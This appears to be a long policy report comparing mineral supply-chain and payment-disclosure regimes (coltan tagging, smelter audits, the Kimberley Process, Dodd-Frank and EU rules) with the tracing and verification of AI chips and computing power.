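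ITSCI's strongest argument is that its tagged coltan exports from Rwanda grew by only about 300 tonnes in 2024, while smuggling at 120 tonnes a month from May to December would come to 960 tonnes. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy before M23 arrived, so 2023 is a poor baseline. Other countries also recorded importing over 2,900 tonnes from Rwanda in 2024, against official exports of 2,384 tonnes. This comparison, the mirror method that some EITI committees use, suggests that part of the smuggled ore never went through ITSCI.

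By 2025 much more of Rwanda's trade was bypassing ITSCI. The tonnage of Rwandan coltan that ITSCI tagged fell by 13% to 2,038 tonnes, while importing countries recorded 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda. In response to the UN investigators' June 2026 report, ITSCI said it had traced only about half of Rwanda's official exports of the three ores. The investigators had found that tin ore exports rose by 58% in a year. ITSCI's tin tonnage fell by 6%, though ITSCI thinks the official total includes metal from a Rwandan smelter outside its scheme.

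The suspensions may explain part of the shift. ITSCI has suspended six exporters for failing to show enough evidence of due diligence. Several suspended exporters turned to Better Mining, a rival scheme run by the consultancy SLR. Better Mining does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds. Traders told Global Witness that two of these exporters bought Rubaya ore while working with the scheme. Better Mining denies tagging conflict ore and asked for more detailed evidence. Whether or not the traders are right, an exporter that can choose between schemes has less reason to fear any one of them. It can escape one scheme's controls by joining another, much as armed groups moved from tin to gold.

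### Eight smelters that passed

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. RMI's auditors assessed all eight in 2024 and 2025, and all passed. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period after M23 took Rubaya, and Global Witness thinks at least four of the smelters had probably processed coltan that financed the war.

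Audit reports listed two of the Chinese smelters as buying nothing from high-risk areas, though customs data showed Rwandan coltan going to them. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) told Global Witness that ore can sit in a warehouse for a year or more, so auditors may not review a 2024 shipment until 2026. Its public reply, *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), adds that shipping records cannot show where ore came from or who controlled the mine, and that auditors look at hundreds or thousands of transactions at each smelter.

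RMI is right that customs data prove little about a single sack, but the audits also prove little, because they examine records that begin when a sack is tagged. An auditor can confirm that a smelter asked its suppliers the right questions and kept the answers without learning whether the answers were true. RMI now says it is considering ways to add wider trade data to its work.

RMI states in its published standard that passing an audit does not make the material conflict-free, but buyers and regulators have given a pass more weight than that. When Global Witness asked Samsung about tantalum from one of the four smelters, the company said it had reviewed its purchases and had no concerns, and cited the smelter's RMI audit. In 2025 the European Union formally recognised the audit programme, so importers can rely on it to meet their legal duties. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the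 companies that report having some of the four smelters in their supply chains.

In *Supply Chain Governance at a Distance*, Sarfaty and Deberdt study how an industry programme became so influential. The two researchers, one of whom had worked with RMI before, interviewed RMI staff, company representatives and independent members of RMI's committees. The American law gave companies little guidance on how to investigate. RMI, which companies had founded in 2008, filled the gap with a questionnaire for suppliers and an audit standard for smelters. These tools became the usual way to comply in the United States, and the EU recommended them too.

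Sarfaty and Deberdt looked most closely at another RMI tool, an online form on which companies rate their own risks across 15 minerals and metals. They found that its categories were vague, its scores barely distinguished good practice from bad, and nobody independent verified the answers. They argue that such tools have turned due diligence from a way of holding companies to account into a way for companies to look legitimate. The criticism fits self-assessment better than the smelter audits, which use outside auditors, although an association of the regulated companies wrote the criteria for both.

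Some companies have stopped relying on the schemes. Apple told Global Witness that it had instructed suppliers to make their smelters suspend purchases of the three ores and gold from the DRC and Rwanda, because it feared that industry certification was no longer adequate. Global Witness recommends that companies stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they check the ore's origin and grade directly before export. ITSCI calls this a blanket boycott that would punish honest miners in Rwanda and contradict the OECD guidance, which Global Witness helped to develop. The objection is serious, given what happened to Congolese miners when buyers left after 2010, but it depends on someone being able to distinguish legitimately mined ore from smuggled ore.

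### Diamonds with government papers

The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds relies on governments instead of industry. It began in 2003, after rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone had paid for their wars with diamonds. Member governments must issue a tamper-resistant certificate with each sealed parcel they export and turn away parcels that arrive without one. Members may trade rough diamonds only with other members, which gives producing countries a strong reason to join. They also share production and trade figures.

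Those shared figures allowed the plausibility check that fails at Tembo. In 2004 the Republic of the Congo, the DRC's smaller neighbour, could not explain why it was exporting far more diamonds than it seemed able to mine. The other members removed it from the scheme for three years, which cut it off from almost all lawful buyers. Outsiders could see both its output and its exports, and they could impose a serious penalty.

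The trade in rebel diamonds has shrunk greatly since the 1990s, partly because of certification. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before certification started. Peace and certification both contributed to the rise in Sierra Leone's official diamond exports, from around $10 million in 2000 to more than $120 million in 2004.

Kimberley Process certificates rule out only diamonds that finance rebel movements fighting legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields, and Human Rights Watch concluded that its soldiers had killed more than 200 people there. Because the soldiers served the state, the diamonds did not count as conflict diamonds. The scheme's members restricted exports from Marange for a time but allowed them again in 2011, and Global Witness, which had campaigned for the scheme, left it that December.

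Changing the Kimberley Process definition of conflict diamonds requires consensus, so any government that a wider definition might cover can block it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine and several Western governments wanted members to discuss whether Russian diamonds were paying for the war. Russia and its allies prevented the discussion, and the G7 countries introduced their own import bans from 2024. Members also spent several years negotiating a definition that would cover more kinds of armed group. Campaigners wanted it to cover violence by soldiers, police and private guards as well. The meetings in Dubai in November 2024 and November 2025 both ended without agreement, and the original wording was still in force when India took over as chair in January 2026.

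### What a better database would fix

Many governments and companies hope that digital records will succeed where paper logbooks and plastic tags failed. For *Aligning upstream and downstream agendas*, a report commissioned by the German development agency GIZ, Merket, Elnour and colleagues (2026) compared 27 digital systems for tracing minerals and interviewed more than 20 people who build, use or regulate them. They concluded that tracking minerals from mine to recycling is now technically possible, but that storing and transmitting data does not by itself make sourcing responsible, which depends on who verifies the data and what they do with it.

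Merket and colleagues mainly recommend interoperability, where systems share identifiers and data formats so that records can pass between them. This would solve the problem of Tembo's five smelters, because a regulator could add up every purchase from the mine, including those under rival schemes. Governments and companies would still have to agree to share the data, which Merket and colleagues consider at least as hard as the engineering.

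A database can't fix a false first entry. If an agent types the wrong mine into a tablet, the error reaches every later user faster and looks more convincing. Merket and colleagues also warn that demanding complete records from every pit would shut out small-scale miners, and suggest starting at the points where traders collect ore. That would be easier for miners, but it would move the first check further from the mine, and at Nzibira, ore arriving at the trading centre made the records false.

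Tags are also weak because nothing ties them to the ore, so anyone can cut open a tagged sack and refill it. An AI chip differs because its manufacturer can build an identifier into it. Germany developed a laboratory test that checks where ore came from by comparing its chemistry with samples from known mines. Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test, questioning its reliability, although specialists broadly accept the method. Laboratories also have to test the ore before smugglers mix it thoroughly with local production, and certainly before it reaches a furnace.

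Software does not change the checkers' dependence on the companies they check, which comes from how the scheme is funded and governed. On 1 May 2026, ITSCI moved from the tin association to a stand-alone organisation with its own board. This partly answers the complaint that buyers' associations were supervising a scheme meant to police buyers, but it does not by itself change who pays. Merket and colleagues found the same imbalance across digital tracing, where manufacturers and brands get most of the benefits and mines and traders bear a disproportionate share of the costs. ITSCI had set a target of raising 10% of its budget from companies that use the metal, more than ten times what they were contributing.

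## Why were the disclosure rules delayed, narrowed or dropped?

The tagging and audit schemes spread because American law made companies ask where their metal came from. Courts, Congress and the SEC have since weakened that law and a companion law on payments to governments, and in 2026 a House committee voted to repeal the minerals law. Both laws were still in force late that year, 16 years after Congress passed them.

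### Three attempts at a payment rule

Section 1504 gave the SEC 270 days from July 2010 to write the payment rule. The SEC took two years, and companies did not file under any version until September 2024. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists describes a lobbying and legal campaign against the rule that lasted more than a decade and was led by Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute.

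The 2012 version of the rule required every company to publish its own report, with no exemptions. The American Petroleum Institute and other trade associations sued, and federal judge John Bates struck the rule down in July 2013, before any company had reported. One of the two errors he identified in his ruling, *American Petroleum Institute v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013), was the SEC's claim that the statute left it no choice about publication. The statute requires companies to report to the SEC, and separately requires the SEC to put "a compilation" of the information online "to the extent practicable". Bates read this as allowing the SEC to collect the reports in confidence and leave sensitive details out of the public version. The SEC could perhaps still require publication, but it had to defend that as its own decision.

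The other error was the SEC's refusal to grant any exemption for Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar, where companies said the law prohibited disclosure. The SEC accepted that the conflict could cost companies billions of dollars, but it refused partly because other governments might then pass secrecy laws to take advantage of an exemption. Bates called the refusal arbitrary because the SEC could have exempted only those four countries, or only laws already in force.

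The SEC's second version, adopted in June 2016, dealt with both objections. The SEC used its own judgement to require publication, and it let companies apply for exemptions case by case. It also defined "project", which the first version had left undefined, as the work under a single contract or licence.

Congress cancelled this version in February 2017, weeks after President Trump took office. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress and the president overturn a recent regulation. Representative Jeb Hensarling told the House that the rule could cost companies $591 million a year and put 10,000 jobs at risk, and regretted that the vote would not repeal section 1504 itself. Six Republican senators who voted to cancel the rule wrote that they strongly supported its anti-corruption aims but feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage.

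The vote also limited what the SEC could do next. An agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law, yet section 1504 still required the SEC to issue a rule. The SEC decided it could make the third version different enough either by hiding the companies' names or by asking for less detail about each project. It kept the names and dropped the contract-by-contract figures, which is why the American filing in the invented Northbank example does not show the shortfall at Red Hill. Campaigners argued that smaller changes would have satisfied Congress. The SEC acknowledged that experience in Europe and Canada suggested lower costs than it had projected in 2016, but said this could not release it from the ban.

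It made several other changes that it said Congress's vote had not required.

| | 2016 version | 2020 version | What outsiders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | One contract or licence | One resource, method and province | Figures for a single mine or field |
| Secrecy laws and contracts | Exemptions case by case | A standing exemption where a foreign law or an existing contract forbids disclosure | Payments that host governments most want to hide |
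| Small and newly public companies | Covered | Exempt, unless Europe or Canada already makes them report | Most small companies' payments |
| Shared ventures | Included | Excluded if the company accounts only for its own share | Payments by some joint ventures |
| Legal status of the report | "Filed" | "Furnished" | One legal route for suing over false statements |
| Deadline after the financial year | 150 days | 270 days | Four months |

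The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two, according to Sweetcrude Reports. Its new definition of a project resembled one the American Petroleum Institute proposed in 2013.

The first filings still contained figures that nobody outside the companies had seen. Gas Processing News' *Big U.S. oil companies reveal massive payments to foreign governments* (2024) reports that ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips paid foreign governments more than $42 billion in 2023, about eight times what they paid the United States. Bloomberg's *Chevron Paid More to African Petrostates Than the US in 2023* (2024) reports that Chevron paid $6.25 billion to Nigeria, Angola and Equatorial Guinea and $1.99 billion to the US government, although it produces more oil and gas in the United States than anywhere else. The comparison understates what Chevron pays in the United States because the rule excludes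 payments to American states and private landowners.

Chevron published its Angolan payments in the filing and stayed in the country, even though companies had told the SEC in 2012 that Angolan law forbade disclosure and that they might have to leave. Angola may have relaxed its rules in the meantime.

### Leaving the EITI

The cancelled payment rule also affected American membership of the EITI. The United States became a candidate in 2014, which required it to publish what oil, gas and mining companies paid it. American law keeps company tax returns confidential, so the government could not publish income tax payments unless companies disclosed them voluntarily or another law required them to. Section 1504 could have supplied the figures, but Congress cancelled the SEC's rule in February 2017.

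In November the Interior Department wrote to the EITI's chair that the United States was withdrawing because American laws prevented it from meeting parts of the standard. The SEC noted in 2020 that the country had remained a supporter of the EITI, which does not require it to report its own revenues. The United States could therefore still encourage poorer countries to publish information that it did not publish itself.

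### The label that companies did not have to print

The conflict minerals rule fared better in court at first. Manufacturers and other business groups challenged it, but in April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the duties to investigate and report. It rejected only the requirement that a company describe its own products as "not found to be" conflict free. The SEC regarded this description as a factual statement, but the majority thought it forced a company to make a moral confession, which the First Amendment does not allow.

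The court reheard the case and reached the same result in August 2015, by two votes to one. The majority added that the government had not shown that the label would reduce armed groups' income or ease the crisis in the DRC. The dissenting judge replied that the law defined the label precisely and that companies could add any explanation they liked.

The ruling removed the one plain conclusion that a shopper or investor might have understood. It also suggests that who publishes the information matters. In the payment case, Bates had pointed out that courts might distinguish between a confidential report to a regulator, a summary published by the government and a statement on a company's own website. A rule requiring companies to report AI chips confidentially to a regulator would probably face less First Amendment risk than one requiring them to label their own products.

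The SEC never rewrote the conflict minerals rule after the court sent it back, and Skadden says the rule is at a practical standstill. In 2017, SEC staff said they would not pursue companies that skip due diligence. That position still holds, so the due diligence requirement has gone unenforced for nine years, though it has not been repealed.

House Republicans now propose to abolish the whole rule. The House Financial Services Committee's memo to members, *July 15, 2025, Full Committee Hearing* (2025), listed draft bills to repeal both section 1502 and section 1504. Six months later, the committee's agenda, *January 22, 2026, Full Committee Markup* (2026), included only the conflict minerals bill, H.R. 7085, which Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a week before. The committee approved it 30 to 24, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us.

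The committee sent the bill to the full House on 19 March. The version printed that day would delete the whole section without replacing it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The official record shows only that the bill was placed on the House calendar, although at least one compliance vendor has told its customers that the House passed it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Passage is unlikely because, under Senate rules, Republicans need some Democratic votes to undo any part of the Dodd-Frank Act (American Banker, *Republicans gear up for Dodd-Frank rollback*).

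On 2 June 2026, Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, also tried to bypass Congress by asking President Trump to end the rule, or at least to revise or waive it. The statute lets a president end the rule by certifying to Congress that armed groups no longer take part in the mineral trade and benefit from it. Hill and Huizenga suggested that the 2025 peace agreements between the DRC and Rwanda might justify this certification, but it would be hard to defend while M23 holds the Rubaya mines. A waiver requires only a finding that it serves national security, but the statute limits it to two years. There appears to have been no public reply.

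### Europe shortens its list

The European Union had gone further than the United States. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required large companies in every industry to look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains and act on it. The duty was to begin in July 2027 and eventually reach EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

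In February 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the directive, arguing that paperwork was making European companies less competitive. Legislators first postponed its start by a year. In February 2026 they postponed it again, to July 2029, and raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. They also dropped common rules that would have let victims sue companies in any member state. The United States had also pressed for changes, and in a joint trade statement in August 2025 the EU agreed to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade.

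The EU postponed separate duties covering cobalt, lithium, nickel and graphite for companies that sell batteries from August 2025 to August 2027. One reason was that Europe did not yet have enough approved bodies to check the companies' work. The EU did not reopen its 2013 payment rules or its 2017 conflict minerals regulation in the simplification package.

### Cost, unusable data and China

Hill and Huizenga give three main reasons for ending the conflict minerals rule: it has cost companies too much, the reports do not reveal whether minerals financed armed groups, and American firms have ceded Central Africa to Chinese competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues in *Support for HFSC Markup* (2026) that securities law is the wrong tool for a geopolitical problem.

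The complaint about the data is the strongest. The GAO's samples support it, and the Commerce Department admitted that it could not tell whether the metal that smelters processed had financed armed groups. If the government cannot find out, a company that makes hearing aids is unlikely to. But Hill and Huizenga also quote the law professor Jeff Schwartz, who blamed the poor filings on the original law, the SEC's rule and the companies' own efforts to comply. Those faults could justify improving the rule as well as repealing it. Companies have also been able to skip due diligence for nine years without risking enforcement, so the filings are weak evidence of what the full rule would have produced.

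Hill and Huizenga's argument about China is weaker than it looks. They say that the rule drove American investors away and so strengthened China's hold on the region's minerals. Some buyers did leave eastern Congo after 2010, and Chinese buyers took up some of the trade. However, the letter's evidence of Chinese control in the DRC includes a report on cobalt and copper mines, and section 1502 covers neither metal. Investors would also still have other reasons to avoid the 3T mines after a repeal, such as war, smuggling and customers' own questions about sourcing.

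Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, promised to defend the whole Dodd-Frank Act against what she called a 15-year campaign to repeal it. APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules* reports a more specific objection, that repeal would weaken market pressure on companies to deal with human rights risks. APA sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the rule. Most filers continued due diligence after enforcement stopped, which gives the objection some support but also suggests that some of the work would continue without a law.

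Oxfam America and EarthRights International, which had campaigned for the payment rule, told the SEC that reviews in other countries had found no significant harm to competition. Rauter's evidence on lost bids and licences makes that claim hard to accept in full. The groups' better argument was that by 2020 many of the companies' rivals were already publishing the same information.

### Why one rule was harder to kill than the other

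Congress left the SEC to decide what a project was, whether each report had to be public and when to grant exemptions. Companies fought over all three, and each defeat delayed the rule by several years. The EU defined a project in the 2013 directive itself, so companies had no regulator's definition to challenge. But detailed legislation is not always safer. Congress wrote the "conflict free" label into the statute, and the appeals court struck down that part.

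In section 1504, Congress required the SEC to write a payment rule, and neither the court nor the 2017 vote could remove that duty. A rule that rests only on a president's order has no such protection, as the Biden order on reporting large AI models showed.

Foreign laws also protected the payment rule. Norway, the EU and Canada required contract-level reports while the United States had no working rule, and the SEC now accepts those reports in place of its own, as Linklaters explains in *SEC finally adopts resource extraction payments disclosure rule*. ExxonMobil's *Form SD* (2025) lists several of these foreign reports. Companies that file them would save little money if section 1504 were repealed, and much of their data would stay public. This may be one reason why the House committee moved against the minerals rule first, though it doesn't explain the choice in either of its memos. The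 industry also had less to gain from repealing the payment rule, since the 2020 version already used a definition close to the industry's own.

The US conflict minerals rule has no close equivalent abroad. The EU's regulation covers importers of metal and ore, so repealing the US rule would leave many American makers of finished goods with no legal duty to ask where their minerals come from. Even when countries have similar laws, the same pressures can weaken them. European legislators cut their due diligence law in response to some of the same complaints about cost and competitiveness, and under pressure from the United States, which was already scaling back its own rules.

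Supporters of both rules also struggled to show results, partly because prevented bribes leave no record. Opponents could cite large compliance bills and research linking the minerals law to more looting. The Congolese miners and Angolan taxpayers whom the laws were meant to help do not vote in American elections. The weak evidence also became a legal problem in the 2015 appeals ruling, when the majority faulted the government for failing to prove that the label would work.

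The payment filings have since given campaigners evidence to show American voters. Aubrey Menard of Oxfam America said the filings would reveal whether Americans were getting a fair deal for their own oil and gas, according to allAfrica's *Chevron Paid More to African Petrostates Than U.S. in 2023*. The minerals rule has produced no comparable figure for American voters.

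## How far are chips and data centres like minerals?

AI chips are easier to trace than ore in most respects, because they come from a few factories and each chip can carry its own identifier. But chip rules are meant to control where a good goes, whereas mineral rules deal with where it came from, so different parties have a reason to cheat.

| Feature | Conflict minerals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
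| Producers | Thousands of mines supply a few hundred smelters | A handful of designers rely mostly on one foundry |
| Identity of each unit | Ore has none; a tag identifies only the sack | The manufacturer can build an identifier into each chip |
| Melting and mixing | Smelters blend ore from many mines | A chip stays whole, and melting destroys it |
| Value | About $2,700 for a 50 kg sack of coltan; far more for the same weight of gold | Often tens of thousands of dollars per chip |
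| Working life | No fixed limit, since people can recycle the metal | Several years |
| Ease of hiding | Easy: sacks cross borders by truck, and gold fits in a pocket | Easy in a crate, hard when thousands run together |
| Who gains from evasion | Armed groups, smugglers and traders | Barred users and the resellers who supply them |

### Fewer producers and better records

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market for all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It is even more dominant in the advanced fabrication and packaging that AI chips need.

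Chip design is less concentrated. Voronoi's *Ranked* converts each designer's output into the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed. By that measure, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the AI computing power that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google supplied about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Nvidia's share is smaller than the 90% reported for data-centre GPUs because this count includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

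A regulator would still need records from far fewer firms than the mineral rules involve. Records from TSMC and the American designers would cover most of the world's new AI computing power. The main gap is China, the country that American export rules target, where those records would miss much of the new computing power. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those shares of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026. The gap may widen before better controls are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

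Chip records also start from more accurate numbers. Nobody knows exactly how much ore the diggers at Rubaya produce, but a chip designer knows how many chips it has sold, even if it keeps the number private. Outside estimates are much rougher. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, which is too wide to show whether a tenth of a year's chips had gone missing. Someone who compared the designers' sales records with counts in data centres could find the shortfall.

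Chips are valuable enough to make careful checking affordable. A data-centre GPU might plausibly sell for $27,000, as much as ten sacks of coltan. A $100 inspection would add less than 0.4% to the price of the chip but almost 4% to the price of a sack. Smugglers can also use the money from such valuable goods to pay for shell companies, forged paperwork and bribes far larger than a Congolese tagging agent's monthly wage.

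Chips go out of date, which would help a register catch up. Participants in a 2025 workshop summarised by Carayannis and colleagues said owners often replace GPUs every two to three years, though Epoch AI notes that people disagree about how long they last. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, chips sold in the latest two years would always make up about 84% of all capacity ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²), so a register that recorded only new chips would cover most computing power within two years.

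Retiring chips creates a loophole, though. Workshop participants said that owners incinerate old chips because recovering the minerals costs too much. If a register accepted owners' reports of incineration without proof, smugglers could easily report working chips as incinerated.

A crate of chips is about as easy to hide as a few sacks of ore. Chips become conspicuous only when someone runs thousands of them together. Smuggled gold can stay hidden even when it is sold openly, because a refiner can melt it with other gold.

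### Where it came from and where it went

A company checking its tantalum needs to know whether a militia taxed the ore, and later events can't change the answer. A chip seller has to consider what the buyer might do after the sale. A buyer who is honest on the day of the sale may resell the chips a year later, so a record that was correct can become false. An annual audit of old paperwork is therefore better suited to minerals than to chips.

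Incentives also differ between minerals and chips. Suppose certified coltan sells for $50 a kilogram and suspect coltan for $30. A trader who gets a genuine tag onto suspect ore earns an extra $20 a kilogram, but has to fool the smelter or find one that doesn't look closely. The phone company further down the supply chain would rather not be fooled, because a journalist may find out. With chips, suppose a lawful buyer pays $27,000 and a barred buyer offers $40,000. The reseller earns an extra $13,000 by selling to the barred buyer, so the final customer is paying for the deception. If enforcement makes chips scarcer for barred buyers, they will offer still more.

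The extractive regimes relied heavily on public pressure, which would be weaker for chips. Shoppers cannot boycott a military laboratory, and its government may regard getting the chips as patriotic. Campaigners could still embarrass a listed chipmaker or cloud company whose products keep turning up in the wrong place. But they would need to know where the chips went, and publishing the locations would also help thieves and foreign spies.

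Chips also differ from minerals in where checks work best. Ore is best checked at or before the smelter. Chips are easiest to count when they leave the factory, but the risk begins after that, as distributors and resellers pass them on. Most end up with a few large owners, which makes oversight easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

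By then designers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, so the 29% that belonged to everyone else came to about 5.8 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision common in AI work, so 50,000 of them reach the 10^20 threshold at which the Biden order required companies to report a cluster. Those 5.8 million could fill more than 100 clusters of that size. Checks on resale matter most for this group, which includes smaller cloud companies and buyers that a regulator may never have heard of.

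### Using chips without moving them

A company that cannot buy chips under export rules may still be able to rent the same chips in another country. Every custody record would be correct, because the chips never leave the data centre. Minerals have no equivalent, since nobody can use a tantalum capacitor remotely.

Renting is also normal in much of the AI industry. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A regulator therefore can't treat a foreign rental as suspicious in itself. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI computing power, a figure that excludes smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company based in one country may build its data centres in another.

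Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, including the real person behind a corporate customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as feasible soon but points out that a customer can split a job between providers. Suppose a rule requires a report on any training run above 10^26 operations, and a customer divides a run just above that size equally among four providers. Each provider sees about 2.5 × 10^25 operations and reports nothing, just as each smelter in the invented Tembo case saw a plausible purchase. Providers could count each customer's chip-hours without looking at its data, but someone would have to add up the counts from all the providers.

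One advantage of chip rental for a regulator is that the owner still holds the chips and can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody can recall smuggled coltan once a smelter has processed it.

As algorithms improve, the chip register becomes a worse guide to who could build a given model, even if it still lists every chip correctly. Suppose training a certain model takes 10^26 operations today and new methods halve the requirement every year. After three years it would take 1.25 × 10^25, and a cluster one-eighth the size could do the job in the same time. Minerals differ in this respect, because a $4 levy on a kilogram of coltan earns M23 the same money even if engineers find better ways to use tantalum.

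Fixed thresholds therefore go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26 because ordinary training runs have grown, while more efficient methods are a reason to lower it. The act allows changes to the threshold but contains no formula for making them.

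### What chip companies already file

Chip companies already take part in the mineral regime, because their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, filed its *Specialized Disclosure Report* for 2025 in May 2026. The company says that it surveyed 184 suppliers, which account for about 65% of its spending on direct suppliers, and that all of them replied. The suppliers named 207 smelters that had passed the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audits.

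Although every supplier surveyed responded, Applied could not trace its metals to a particular smelter, country or mine. Most suppliers listed the smelters for their whole company instead of for the parts they sold to Applied, and they relied on their own suppliers for this information, in chains often eight to ten levels deep. Some reported possible purchases from two gold refineries in the DRC or its neighbours that had not passed an audit (the filing names two but then refers to "these three smelters"). The rule did not require Applied to get an independent audit of its due diligence, and it did not commission one.

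Parts of this system could also work for a chip report. Applied has contracts that oblige suppliers to answer, staff who chase the replies, a rule to keep records for five years and a senior officer who signs the result. But a chip report would have to trace products forward to customers instead of tracing minerals back to the mine. That should be easier for Applied, which sells machines to chip factories and provides spare parts and servicing after the sale, so it doesn't have to work through ten levels of suppliers to learn who has its products.

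A chip report would need to avoid the company-level answers that spoiled the minerals survey. If a distributor reported only that it supplies data centres in Asia, a regulator would learn as little about any one chip as Applied learned about its gold. The distributor would have to list chip identifiers and buyers, and the regulator would probably have to keep that list confidential.

### Lessons that others have drawn from mining

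Most published work that applies mining or supply-chain assurance to AI is about the harm done in making the hardware, so it still focuses on where things came from. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that checks on AI systems should extend to mining, labour and energy use. They review four tools from other industries (impact assessments, reporting and audits, sustainable investing, and certification) and find that most are immature or poorly applied to these harms in AI. The proposal makes sense for mining, but the eight smelters that passed their audits are a reason for caution about certification.

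Bradshaw and Munro (2025), in *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*, suggest using existing bodies, including the EITI and the OECD, to coordinate standards for the minerals that AI hardware needs. This would save the cost of building new institutions, but its reach would be limited. China produces 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, according to the same paper, and it does not implement the EITI standard.

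*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on a two-day workshop with people from industry, universities and government, where one proposal was a compulsory emissions label to replace voluntary company reports. Restaurant hygiene grades worked because diners could go to another restaurant. Buyers of AI chips have few alternatives, and Epoch AI reports that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out, so a label might change little until supply improves. It could still help a government that wanted to tax or cap emissions.

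The workshop that Carayannis and colleagues reported comes closest to a general lesson, that transparency works only when law backs it. This applies to where chips go as much as to where cobalt comes from. Participants suggested putting pressure on the boards of companies registered in the EU, the United States, Canada and Australia. Those boards can control their own firms' sales, but a reseller elsewhere may ignore them. None of these works offers a way to follow a chip after its sale.

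### Are nuclear safeguards a better model?

Writers concerned with security usually look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and the paper argues that computing power strongly affects what an AI system can do, as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield.

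Nuclear inspection is a better comparison than mining for checking a treaty. Nuclear inspectors ask where material went, have a legal right to enter declared sites and can keep sensitive details confidential. They also use a material balance, an account in which production must equal declared stocks plus known losses. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, sends 500 elsewhere and scraps 300. It should end the year with 11,200. If inspectors find 11,050, the owner has to explain 150 missing chips.

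Chips are easier to account for than uranium. Uranium can be a gas, a liquid or a powder, so inspectors have to allow for measurement error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use unique identifiers to check that the right chips are present and count them. A small shortfall of chips would also matter less, since 150 chips are far too few to train one of the largest models in a reasonable time.

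The comparison with minerals is weaker when inspectors need to know what chips are being used for. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and so distinguish power-station fuel from weapons material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a data centre contains no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Software can help if the operator cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise the work.

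*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a substitute called compute accounting, in which declared uses should add up to nearly all the computing that a cluster did. Small errors in estimating that total can hide a lot of computing. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. Chips never run at their peak for long, so suppose inspectors assume 40%, or about 10^26 operations, and the owner declares exactly that much work. The account would balance, but if the chips really ran at 50%, the owner did about 3 × 10^25 more operations in secret, roughly three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

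Treaty proposals call for constant monitoring of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous checks on chip use at declared sites, and owners would have to switch chips off if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. It notes that the IAEA already relies on more than 1,400 cameras, about 400 sensors and over 23,000 seals.

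Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the IAEA's layers of inspection with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment programme. Swabs can pick up tiny traces of uranium, while an inspector looking for hidden chips would have to rely on signs such as heat, power lines and purchase records. An exile group also helped expose Iran's programme by publicly naming the Natanz enrichment site in August 2002, months before inspectors visited.

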